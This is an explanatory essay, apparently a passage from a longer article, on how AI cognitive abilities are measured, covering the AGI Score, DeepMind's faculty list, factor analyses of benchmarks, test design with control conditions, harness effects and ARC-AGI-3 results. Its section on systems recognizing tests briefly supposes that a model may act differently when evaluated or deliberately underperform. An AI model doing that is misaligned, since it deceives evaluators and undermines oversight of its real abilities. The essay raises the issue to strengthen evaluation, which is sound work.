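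The published scores are now old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the latest profile describes a 2025 model, and current systems may have a different one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5 a score of 58, one point more than in the current paper. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the framework, wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* with a journalist (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). They argue that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Khoja personally gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

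### The two lists side by side

The two lists of ten overlap less than one might expect. Many of DeepMind's faculties correspond to pieces of several CHC-based components.

| DeepMind's faculty | Where the AGI Score covers it |
|---|---|
| Perception | visual processing, auditory processing, reading comprehension |
| Generation | writing, making images and videos, synthetic speech, moving a pointer |
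| Attention | no component; some visual search tasks |
| Learning | long-term memory storage |
| Memory | general knowledge, long-term memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | deduction and induction; parts of mathematics |
| Metacognition | no component; avoiding invented answers is related |
| Executive functions | working memory; planning and adaptation, under reasoning |
| Problem solving (composite) | on-the-spot reasoning, mathematical word problems |
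| Social cognition (composite) | no component; theory of mind, under reasoning |
| No faculty | speed |

Metacognition is the clearest omission from the CHC-based list. The nearest test, worth four points, allows a system without internet access to invent answers to fewer than 5% of short factual questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A system could pass by recognizing which answers it doesn't know, which is metacognition, but it could also pass by knowing nearly all the answers or by declining every question. A test of metacognition would have to record the system's confidence as well as its answers.

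Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the objection that they leave out social ability. They say that interpersonal skills are spread across the components, with theory of mind under reasoning, empathy under common sense, and recognizing facial emotion under image captioning. This covers understanding other people better than dealing with them. Theory of mind is worth 2 points out of 100, and no task requires a system to negotiate or cooperate. A system could get full marks even if it could explain why someone was annoyed but always made them angrier.

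The AGI Score includes executive functions but scatters them across its components. Its adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told whether each choice was right, and has to find a new rule when the old one stops working without warning. DeepMind would place this under cognitive flexibility. The task is worth one point, and GPT-5 didn't score it. Speed is worth ten points. Dropping speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, and rescaling the other nine components would raise GPT-5's score only from 57 to 60. For that model, the disagreement about speed matters much less than the one about tools.

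### A division for policymakers

In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which are meant for governments. They divide abilities into nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from tasks that AI systems mastered long ago to full human equivalence. Experts placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

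An education ministry could compare such levels with what a teacher's job requires without knowing what any benchmark measures. The OECD also gives creativity its own scale, which neither list of ten does, and includes metacognition and social interaction. However, a single level can hide a large difference between abilities. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge in the AGI Score and 0 for storing new memories, but the OECD puts knowledge, learning and memory on one scale.

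### Do models' scores fall into separate abilities?

Researchers can check whether abilities are distinct in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and looking for factors in the scores, as psychologists do with people. The results so far mostly support one large factor.

An early exception was a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, and colleagues. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they analysed the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (which includes completing sentences) and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, which is consistent with a general factor above them. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters,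 the adjustable values that training sets, so differences in size could statistically account for about half of the variation in comprehension (0.70² = 0.49).

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a factor that loaded on every benchmark they used, with an average loading of 0.81, and accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the results. They called it "artificial general ability". A smaller factor combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge, two abilities that CHC theory separates in humans.

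Later studies have found larger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. That analysis used principal components, which are weighted combinations of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. If *n* tests all correlate equally at *r*, the largest component's share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With five tests, a share of 90% would require correlations of about 0.88.

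The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure, and including it might have lowered that figure. But a single correlation is also unreliable with so few models.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) likewise found a single general factor in leaderboard scores from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The factor explained most of the pattern in the scores, but for the later version of the leaderboard, the one-factor model fitted well only after four rounds of changes. These changes allowed particular pairs of benchmarks to be related in ways the factor didn't explain. One such pair was MMLU-Pro and GPQA, both of which depend heavily on knowledge.

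*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a similar result. The analysis compared the sizes of its components with those from random data of the same shape, and found one large component and a second of borderline significance. The second is called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high on it tended to be good at agentic tasks, which involve acting over many steps, but bad at vision and mathematics. This might be a real division between abilities, or it might equally reflect what one company chose to train for.

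Another comparison, by Epoch AI, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the categories corresponded to quite separate abilities, the gap should be much larger.

### Why the scores rise together

A strong general factor across models can arise without a general ability within each one. Suppose two old models and two new ones take a reasoning test and an attention test. One old model scores 20 on reasoning and 30 on attention, and the other scores 30 and 20. One new model scores 80 on reasoning and 90 on attention, and the other scores 90 and 80. Within each generation, the model that is better at reasoning is worse at attention. But across all four models the scores correlate at 0.95, because the new models score much higher on both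 tests.

Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Newer models have usually had more computing power, more data and better training methods, all of which can improve many abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, including Ilić and Gignac's, which found that models' capabilities were closely related to the computing power used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Developers also train on similar text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. If they all add more mathematics and more code in the same year, scores in both will rise together even if training on one doesn't improve the other. Leaderboards may also include several versions of one underlying model, whose scores are far from independent.

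Human intelligence research also faces this problem, since age and schooling affect many abilities, but psychologists can compare people of the same age and education. AI researchers could compare models of similar size and date, or remove the effect of computing power before looking for factors. This would leave fewer models and smaller differences between them, so the results would be noisier. If a general factor remained, it would be better evidence that the abilities depend on each other.

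Cognitive profiles would still be useful even if there were a real general factor, because they compare models with people, while a general factor describes how models differ from one another. Suppose every new model improves in both reasoning and attention, but each one stays far above the human median in reasoning and far below it in attention. Reasoning and attention scores would be highly correlated across models, but every profile would still be jagged.

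Factor analysis can't detect an ability on which all the test-takers score alike, whether they are people or AI systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on memory storage. Most of the studies above used tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. Their general factor may be broad within that range, but it provides little evidence about abilities the tests left out, such as learning over weeks.

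For similar reasons, the factors that psychologists find in people may not exist in machines. Human factors describe how people differ from one another, and those differences come from brains, genes and upbringings that no model has. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further and concludes that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*. It attributes the models' factor to training data, architecture, sensitivity to wording and the way models split text into tokens. These influences are plausible, but the paper's formula combines them without measuring any of them. The paper also treats eight models' perfect scores on a 50-item knowledge test as a sign that human tests don't work on AI, because the chance of all eight guessing every answer is about 1 in 10<sup>120</sup>. But the models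 probably knew the answers. Their perfect scores show that the test was too easy to tell them apart, which also happens when people who know a subject well take an easy test.

Researchers can test these groupings more directly by checking whether tasks that supposedly measure the same ability predict one another better than they predict tasks from other groups. Hou and colleagues found that psychological groupings had no reliable advantage over random ones, which is therefore stronger evidence against human-based lists than a large general factor is, although the finding comes from text versions of only 13 tasks. Experiments could go further by changing one part of a system, as brain injuries do in patients. If adding a memory module improved recall across sessions and left attention unchanged, while another change improved attention and left recall unchanged, the two abilities would be separable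 in that system, even if their scores correlated closely across models on a leaderboard.

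## Which abilities lack tests, and how to build a test that isolates one

Burnell and colleagues give metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as examples of areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps. When they announced their paper a day later, they added executive functions and said the gap was largest for these five. This is an expert judgement, because they don't count the existing tests or say how many would be enough. Psychologists have published tests of attention for decades, and the AGI Score includes a few tasks for working memory and theory of mind, but there are still too few tests that measure the right ability with items models cannot have seen in training.

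Kang and Aaron (2026) estimate in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that more than ten new benchmarks appear every day. Both work at Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions.

### Why knowledge is easier to test

Burnell and colleagues say that problem solving, perception and world knowledge already have many useful benchmarks. One likely reason, for knowledge and problem solving, is that they are easy to test. A history question, for example, has an agreed answer, examiners have already written thousands like it, and a program can mark the replies. When models master one set of questions, researchers can write a harder set. Language models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and this made it hard to tell the best models apart. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center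 for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduced a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, in response.

The five under-tested abilities are harder to test because a single score usually can't reveal them. Learning is a change, so the tester has to know what the system could do before it studied the material. A test of metacognition has to compare how sure the system is with how often it is right. A test of distraction needs the same task without the distraction, and a test of cognitive flexibility needs a rule that changes partway through. Testing social cognition often requires a partner who responds, and people may disagree about what the right response was.

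Another reason, Kang and Aaron suggest, is that AI researchers and other technical people write most of the tests and know only part of what needs testing. They also point out that without a benchmark for an ability, developers have no measured target for improving it. If so, missing tests could make jagged profiles worse, because developers would keep improving the abilities they can already measure.

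### Five requirements

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks in a cognitive test, each to guard against a different cause of misleading scores.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Targeted at a specific ability | a low score could come from any of several weaknesses |
| Held out | the system may have seen the answers, or a strategy for finding them, in training |
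| Independently verified | nobody outside the team can catch a wrong answer key or a setting that favours one system |
| Varied in difficulty for people | the test may miss tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard, or fail to reach the limits of human ability |
| Varied in structure and format | a quirk of one format may raise or lower every score |

A test made up only of tasks that people find hard would miss some of the strangest failures of AI systems. ARC-AGI-2, for example, consists of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training can solve every puzzle in the set, though not necessarily that any one person can solve them all. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private puzzles. Newer systems have passed that score, but a test of only university mathematics would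 not have revealed this weakness.

Format affects people's scores too. In a well-known logic puzzle, people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many more get it right when a rule of the same form is about who may drink alcohol. A tester who used only the first version would underestimate how well people reason about rules, and one who used only the second might overestimate it.

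It is hard to keep a test secret while letting others verify it, because an auditor has to see the items and every extra reader might leak them. Testing a commercial model over the internet also sends the questions to the company that runs it. Repeated scoring can weaken a hidden test even without a leak, because competitors who get a score for each entry can learn something about the hidden items by seeing which changes raise it. ARC Prize (2024) received 17,789 entries to its contest that year. Its later test, ARC-AGI-3, uses a hidden set of video-game-like environments that systems cannot memorize in advance (ARC Prize, 2026). This protects against contamination, but the organisers still have to limit how often each competitor can try.

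### Building a test of one ability

Suppose a tester wants to measure how well a system ignores irrelevant information, which is part of selective attention. Each item is a set of office messages followed by a question. In one item, a message says Priya's parcel will reach the front desk at 2:15, and a later one says the driver is running 40 minutes late. The question asks when she can collect it, and the answer is 2:55. The other messages give times for other parcels, including one that Priya collected last week.

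Before running the test, the tester should list the reasons other than distraction that a system could fail. It might add 40 minutes to 2:15 incorrectly. It might lose information in any long text, whatever its subject. It might not link the two messages to the same delivery. Or it might answer "five to three" and be marked wrong because the scoring program accepts only digits.

The tester then needs a control condition, a second version of the task that removes only the difficulty under study. A good control replaces the extra messages with equally long ones about the office kitchen that mention no parcels or times. Deleting the extra messages would also make the text shorter. Here are invented results for two systems, with 200 items in each condition.

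| | Correct with tempting messages | Correct with neutral messages | Loss from temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 62% | 64% | 2 points |
| System B | 80% | 98% | 18 points |

The tempting messages hardly affect A but lower B's score by 18 points, so A is better at ignoring distractions. A tester who saw only the first column would conclude the opposite. B is still the better choice for running the front desk, since it gets more answers right in both conditions. But someone who wanted to improve A would waste effort by working on its attention. A third version of the task, in which the second message gives the new time directly, could help to find A's problem. If A scored close to 100% on that version, the problem would probably be the arithmetic.

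A loss is less certain than either score it comes from, because it combines the random error in both. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the 16-point difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 5.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 27 points. With only 50 items in each condition, the interval would include zero, so the tester couldn't rule out that the two systems were equally distractible. Tests with control conditions therefore need many more items than a simple quiz does.

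The loss can be measured in percentage points or as a share of each system's correct answers. The share may be fairer, because A gets 36% of the items wrong even without distraction, and distraction can't do any further harm on those items. A loses about 3% of its correct answers, and B loses about 18%. Both measures rank A and B the same way, but they can disagree for other systems. A system that falls from 20% to 10% loses fewer points than one that falls from 100% to 85%, but it loses half of its correct answers. The tester should choose the measure before seeing the results.

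Next, a program can generate items by drawing names, times and delays from long lists and calculating each answer. It can make a new set for every run, so the exact questions will never have appeared online. The program should also vary where the relevant messages appear. If they always came last, a system could do well by using the last two times mentioned.

The tester should then present the same problem in several formats, such as an email thread, a table and the transcript of a phone call, with both multiple-choice and open questions. If A resists distraction in emails but not in tables, its small loss in the emails is poor evidence that its attention is good in general.

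Finally, the tester should pilot the test on a small group of people and a few systems. If half the people say Priya can collect her parcel at 2:15, the message about the delay may be badly worded. If every system gets every item right, the test is too easy to compare them. It also helps to run a crude program that guesses or always picks the last time mentioned, because barely beating it is weak evidence that a system has the ability. Kaggle takes a similar precaution with its game-based tests. Kang and Aaron say models usually beat random play, but sometimes by less than their team expected.

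None of this removes task impurity completely. In the parcel test, the tempting messages also make it harder to work out which parcel the question is about, and a tester could reasonably call that a comprehension problem. A control condition only rules out explanations the tester thought of. When testers disagree about the others, they have good reason to design another control.

### Familiar puzzles

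Tests from psychology are especially prone to contamination because textbooks, papers and websites describe them in detail, often with the answers. In one familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists use the puzzle to see whether people can resist the tempting answer. A language model trained on hundreds of copies of the puzzle can give the right answer from memory, so its success doesn't show that it has this ability.

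Changing the objects and prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle would catch a model that had memorized only the answer, but not one that had memorized how to solve it. Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of strategies, as well as solutions, as contamination. One way to check for it is to change the puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. If the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball, then the ball costs 10 cents. A model that still answers 5 cents has probably recognized the puzzle and missed the change. However, a correct answer to the changed version doesn't prove that the model can avoid tempting wrong answers in general. Testing that would require an unfamiliar task that also has a tempting wrong answer.

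Contamination also affects the comparison with people. Most adults in a human baseline have never studied psychology, so a famous test may be new to them but already in the model's training data. A tester could exclude people who already know the test, but has no equivalent way to find a model that wasn't trained on it.

### Wording and repetition

Burnell and colleagues warn that prompt quality can dramatically affect how informative the results are. Suppose a system scores 71, 74, 58, 76 and 73 on five wordings of the same attention test, all of which people understand equally well. The tester could report the average, about 70, or the best score, 76. The average is a better guide to what an ordinary user will get, while the best score may be closer to what the system can do when the instructions suit it. Either choice is defensible if every system gets the same treatment. But a tester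 who reports the score for the best wording should choose that wording on a separate set of practice items, because trying many wordings on the real test and keeping the highest score favours wordings that scored well by chance.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, especially in tasks with many steps. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a later benchmark of 544 prompts that measures whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting a question right on each attempt has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. A person who knows what day comes after Tuesday will get it right every time, so testing a question only once could hide a real difference between people and AI systems.

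Reducing random variation can take many trials. Kaggle also compares models at poker, where luck has a large effect on every hand, and Kang and Aaron report that the comparison took about 400,000 hands to reach statistical significance. They don't give the threshold they used, and most cognitive tests involve less luck than poker, so the number isn't a general guide.

Their poker results also show how a propensity can look like a lack of ability. They say some newer models do worse than older ones because the newer models are more averse to risk.

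### When a system recognizes the test

Even new test items can be obvious as test items. Real office workers seldom send 30 messages that all mention parcels and then ask one precise question. A language model trained on many psychology papers may recognize the kind of experiment, as a psychology student would.

Recognizing a test can affect a model's score because the model may know what is coming. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, part of the difficulty for people is noticing that the rule has changed. A model that recognizes the test can expect the change from the start, so a high score may reflect its knowledge of the test more than its cognitive flexibility. This is a form of contamination, and unfamiliar tasks are the best defence against it.

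Second, the system may behave differently because it expects to be evaluated. It might check its work more carefully than it would for a user. This is less serious for a test of ability, since psychologists also ask people to do their best. Deliberate underperformance is more serious, because a system that failed on purpose would appear to lack an ability it has. A control condition would not help if the system adjusted its answers there too. Recognizing a test is more damaging when the test measures propensities, because it is meant to show what a system does when it is not trying to impress anyone.

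A tester can estimate how much recognizing a test affects a system's score by presenting items from the same test in two settings. In the parcel test, half the items could appear under the heading "Attention test", and the other half could appear among the ordinary tasks of an assistant that manages a mailbox. If the scores are similar, either recognition makes little difference or the system recognized both versions. The tester could also ask the system afterwards whether it thought it was taking a test, but its answer is weak evidence because the question itself suggests that it was.

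### Testing a model or a whole system

A language model usually runs inside a harness, software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory, and may let it call other models. The tester has to decide whether to test the model by itself or the whole system.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system rather than the model alone. They argue that isolating the model will become less practical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They also think the result would poorly predict how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain has modules too, and we don't measure a person's intelligence with one of them removed. This comparison is limited, because a customer can quickly replace a harness. Burnell and colleagues concede the main drawback of their approach, which is that a model's intelligence then depends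 on what someone has built around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

Kang and Aaron give an example of how much this can matter. After Kaggle published a benchmark with one AI company, a competing company objected to the results, reran the benchmark, and published a substantially better score for its own model. According to Kang, the competitor had turned on compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long task so that the model has room to continue. Kaggle hadn't used it for any model. Both scores could be accurate, but they are for different systems. Using compaction for only one company's model makes the comparison unfair, while leaving it off for every model may underestimate the performance of the models customers can buy.

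Aaron also cites a company's claim, in a blog post, that coding performance differed by 22% depending on the harness, while the leading models were within a couple of percentage points of each other. He hadn't verified the claim, and it is unclear whether the 22% is relative or in percentage points.

Tools can make it unclear which ability a test measures. Suppose the assistant in the parcel test uses a search function to pull out every message containing "Priya". The model then sees only a few messages and has much less to ignore. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, so by their standard the assistant deserves credit for handling the distraction. But the tester has learned almost nothing about the model's own attention, which will matter when the distracting messages also mention Priya. Burnell and colleagues say that testers will have to settle such problems test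 by test, and that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools.

Testing the system with and without each tool is probably the most informative approach. If tempting messages lower the assistant's score by 3 points with search on and by 20 with it off, search accounts for most of its resistance to distraction. This works only when the company lets outsiders turn tools off.

In either case, testers need to record the exact model version, its settings, the harness and the tools with each score. Kang and Aaron note that companies retire old models and that it may be unclear which model an online service is using. A tester who repeats an attention test a year later on a product with the same name may be testing a different system.

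### The Kaggle contest

To get more tests written, Google DeepMind and Kaggle ran a contest from March 17 to April 16, 2026. Entrants designed benchmarks for one of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing and tried them on a selection of leading models through Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each category and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. The organisers planned to announce the results on June 1.

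Kang and Aaron argue for an open contest on the grounds that outsiders know things AI companies don't. Their example, from outside the contest, is an engineer in Turkey with 20 years' experience of wastewater plants. He knew of fatal accidents in which people hadn't followed safety procedures, and he built a benchmark to test whether AI could help prevent them. They also point out that many people couldn't afford access to five companies' models, so a contest needs to provide it. A month is long enough to run a new benchmark on several models, but very short for recruiting a representative sample of adults to take the same test.

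Judging the entries was harder to automate than running them. Kang says that assessing innovation and creativity still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree takes further work. GAUGE, a test of whether models act on their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, the winners' company. One Kaggle user later published a complaint alleging inconsistencies in how entries were evaluated and winners were selected. Whether or not the complaint was fair, winning a prize does not provide the independent verification that Burnell and colleagues ask for.

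The contest also inherently conflicted with the requirement for held-out tests, because publishing the questions exposes them to contamination. Kang describes open-source results as part of the purpose of such contests, so that others can learn from the entries. An entry that generates new questions avoids the worst of the contamination, because its author can publish the method and keep each new set of questions private.

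*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes one such entry, in the category for executive functions. It tests planning by asking a model to assign employees to shifts under a set of constraints. A program generates each problem, and optimization software finds the best schedule, so the model can be scored from 0 to 100 on how close it comes to that schedule. The problems range from 105 shifts to 3,360. The models averaged 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

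The models' ranking changed with problem size. On the small problems, Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model from Google, scored 99.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.1. On the large ones, Claude Opus 4.6 led by 47.6 to 39.4. A test that used only one size would have given an incomplete comparison of their planning ability.

The entry describes the benchmark as isolating planning from general reasoning, but this is doubtful. A larger schedule takes more planning, but it also means more text to read, more constraints to keep in mind and a much longer answer to write without mistakes. Any of these could cause the fall in scores. One possible control is to give the model a finished schedule of the same size in a different layout and ask it to copy the assignments into the required format. If models that scored badly on the large problems also made many copying mistakes, their low scores would be weaker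 evidence of poor planning.

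## Testing learning

A test of learning needs at least two scores, one from before the system studies the material and one from soon afterwards. A model that answers 90% of questions about a tax code after reading it has learned little if it could already answer 85%. A third score, taken later, measures how much the system has kept, which Burnell and colleagues count as memory.

Language models are trained on so much text that testers struggle to find anything new to teach them. Even unpublished puzzles can belong to a familiar type. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an example from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which models receive coloured grids as arrays of numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, though the prompt had mentioned neither the colour scheme nor the benchmark. The foundation infers that the model's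 training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also believes that leading models have been trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Such a model has less to learn from the examples in each puzzle than a person who has never seen that type of puzzle.

### Six kinds of learning

Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, but they don't say how well existing tests cover each one. The ARC benchmarks cover some of them much better than others.

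| Kind of learning | Example | A test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | working out from a few pictures what a category of shapes has in common | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 |
| Associative learning | noticing that a wall moves whenever a red square appears | ARC-AGI-3, in part |
| Reinforcement learning | finding out by trial which button opens a door | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Observational learning | learning a knot by watching someone tie it | none in the ARC series |
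| Procedural learning | getting better at a task by practising it | ARC-AGI-3, in part |
| Language learning | picking up the grammar of a new language, or a new programming language | an invented cipher, in the AGI Score's memory tests |

A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows three pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The test-taker works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so solving one helps little with the next. This is a good test of forming a concept from a few examples, but the test-taker doesn't practise the concept or have to remember it afterwards. A tester could also reasonably count the puzzles as a test of fluid reasoning, which Burnell and colleagues place under problem solving rather than learning.

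Observational learning would be fairly easy to add to a test made of games. A tester could show a system a recording of someone completing the first two levels, then compare its play on the third level with that of a system that had seen no recording. Procedural learning is harder to test because a language model may follow written instructions perfectly on its first attempt, leaving no room to improve with practice. The task therefore has to be one that instructions alone can't teach.

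### Prompts, notes and weights

An AI system can learn in several ways, which differ mainly in how long the learning lasts. Suppose a company tells its assistant that taxi fares over $40 now need a manager's approval. If that message is still in the context window when the next claim arrives, the assistant can apply the rule without any change to the model. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect normally ends with the conversation.

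The assistant could also save the rule in a file and read the file at the start of every conversation. Its performance next week then depends on what it wrote down and whether it opens the right file. A developer could instead train the model further on examples of the rule, which changes its weights. The rule would then be available in every conversation, though further training can damage the model's earlier knowledge.

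Burnell and colleagues would give credit for any of these. To find out which one is at work, a tester can remove them one at a time. If the assistant loses the rule when the conversation ends, the rule was only in the context. If it loses the rule when someone deletes its files, the rule was in the notes. If the rule survives both, it is probably in the weights or in a store that the company hasn't disclosed.

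Some contest entries already change their weights during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* describes test-time training, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's examples before answering it, and credits this method with the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 contests. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, taking about 20 minutes on one graphics card. With only 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. But it keeps nothing it learned from one puzzle to the next, so changing the weights doesn't by itself make learning last.

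### Chollet's measure of intelligence

CompressARC's scores are low, but it gets them from almost no data. Whether that is impressive depends on what one thinks intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued that skill is a poor measure of it because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some detail, his formula is:

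*I* = the average, over a range of tasks, of (*v* × *GD*) ÷ (*P* + *E*)

Here *v* is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill at a task. *GD*, the generalization difficulty, is how much of a good solution the system must work out beyond what the training examples provide. *P* is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and *E* is the experience it gets while learning. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to that level of skill.

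Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with *v* = 1 and *GD* = 0.6. The first starts with *P* = 0.1 and needs *E* = 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The second starts with *P* = 0.5 and needs *E* = 0.7, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. The first system is four times as intelligent by this measure, although both would get the same score on a test of final skill.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet defined them by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general procedure can find those. For a language model, even a rough estimate of *P* would require knowing how much it had already learned about the task from its training data. A reasonable objection to this approach is that users mostly care about skill. A translation system that needed a billion sentences to learn Finnish may still be the best one available. Chollet's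 measure is more relevant to how a system will handle work that nobody has prepared it for.

*ARC Prize 2025*, which Chollet co-authored, overstates the contrast between AI and humans when it claims that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on their knowledge of a subject in a way that human reasoning does not. People also reason much better when the subject is familiar, as in the card puzzle about drinking ages.

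### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation follows Chollet in defining AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which lets testers quantify part of his idea.

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell, or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

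The designers tried to keep *P* low and similar for everyone. The games assume only what people learn very early in life, such as that objects persist and fall, and that some things move with a purpose. They contain no words, numbers or pictures of keys, and they don't use green to mean "go". Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a rough check, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

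The score is based on the number of actions, which roughly measures *E*. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level for the first time and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck would score (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15, or 15%, for the game.

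The official score doesn't separate the actions a player uses to learn the rules from those used to carry out a plan. Suppose a person completes a level in 50 actions and a system takes 70, which gives the system a score of 51%. If both play the level again, knowing the rules, the person might need 20 actions and the system 40. Each would then have used 30 actions to learn, and the system's lower score would reflect worse planning. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the gap between a player's first attempt and the shortest possible solution gives a similar estimate of how many actions went into learning.

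### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for exploring unfamiliar environments, counts 183 levels in these 25. Another 55 games are fully private and reserved for a contest. The foundation tests commercial models on the remaining 55, which it calls semi-private because the models' owners could in principle see them. The private and semi-private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

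| System | What it keeps from one move to the next | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | its visible replies | semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | its visible replies | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | its visible replies | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | its private reasoning as well, with compaction | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | its visible replies | semi-private | 30.16% |
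| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | notes it chooses to keep | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | its private reasoning as well, with compaction | semi-private | 99.9% |

The best score at release was very low. If every game had five levels, a system could score 0.50% by matching people on the first level of four games and completing nothing else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

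A score of 100% is also more than most people would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Both of Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the difference between them lies in what the model could remember. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only what the model writes in its visible notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, keeps the private reasoning between moves and turns on compaction, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

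OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model had to work out each game afresh at every move because it had access to its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

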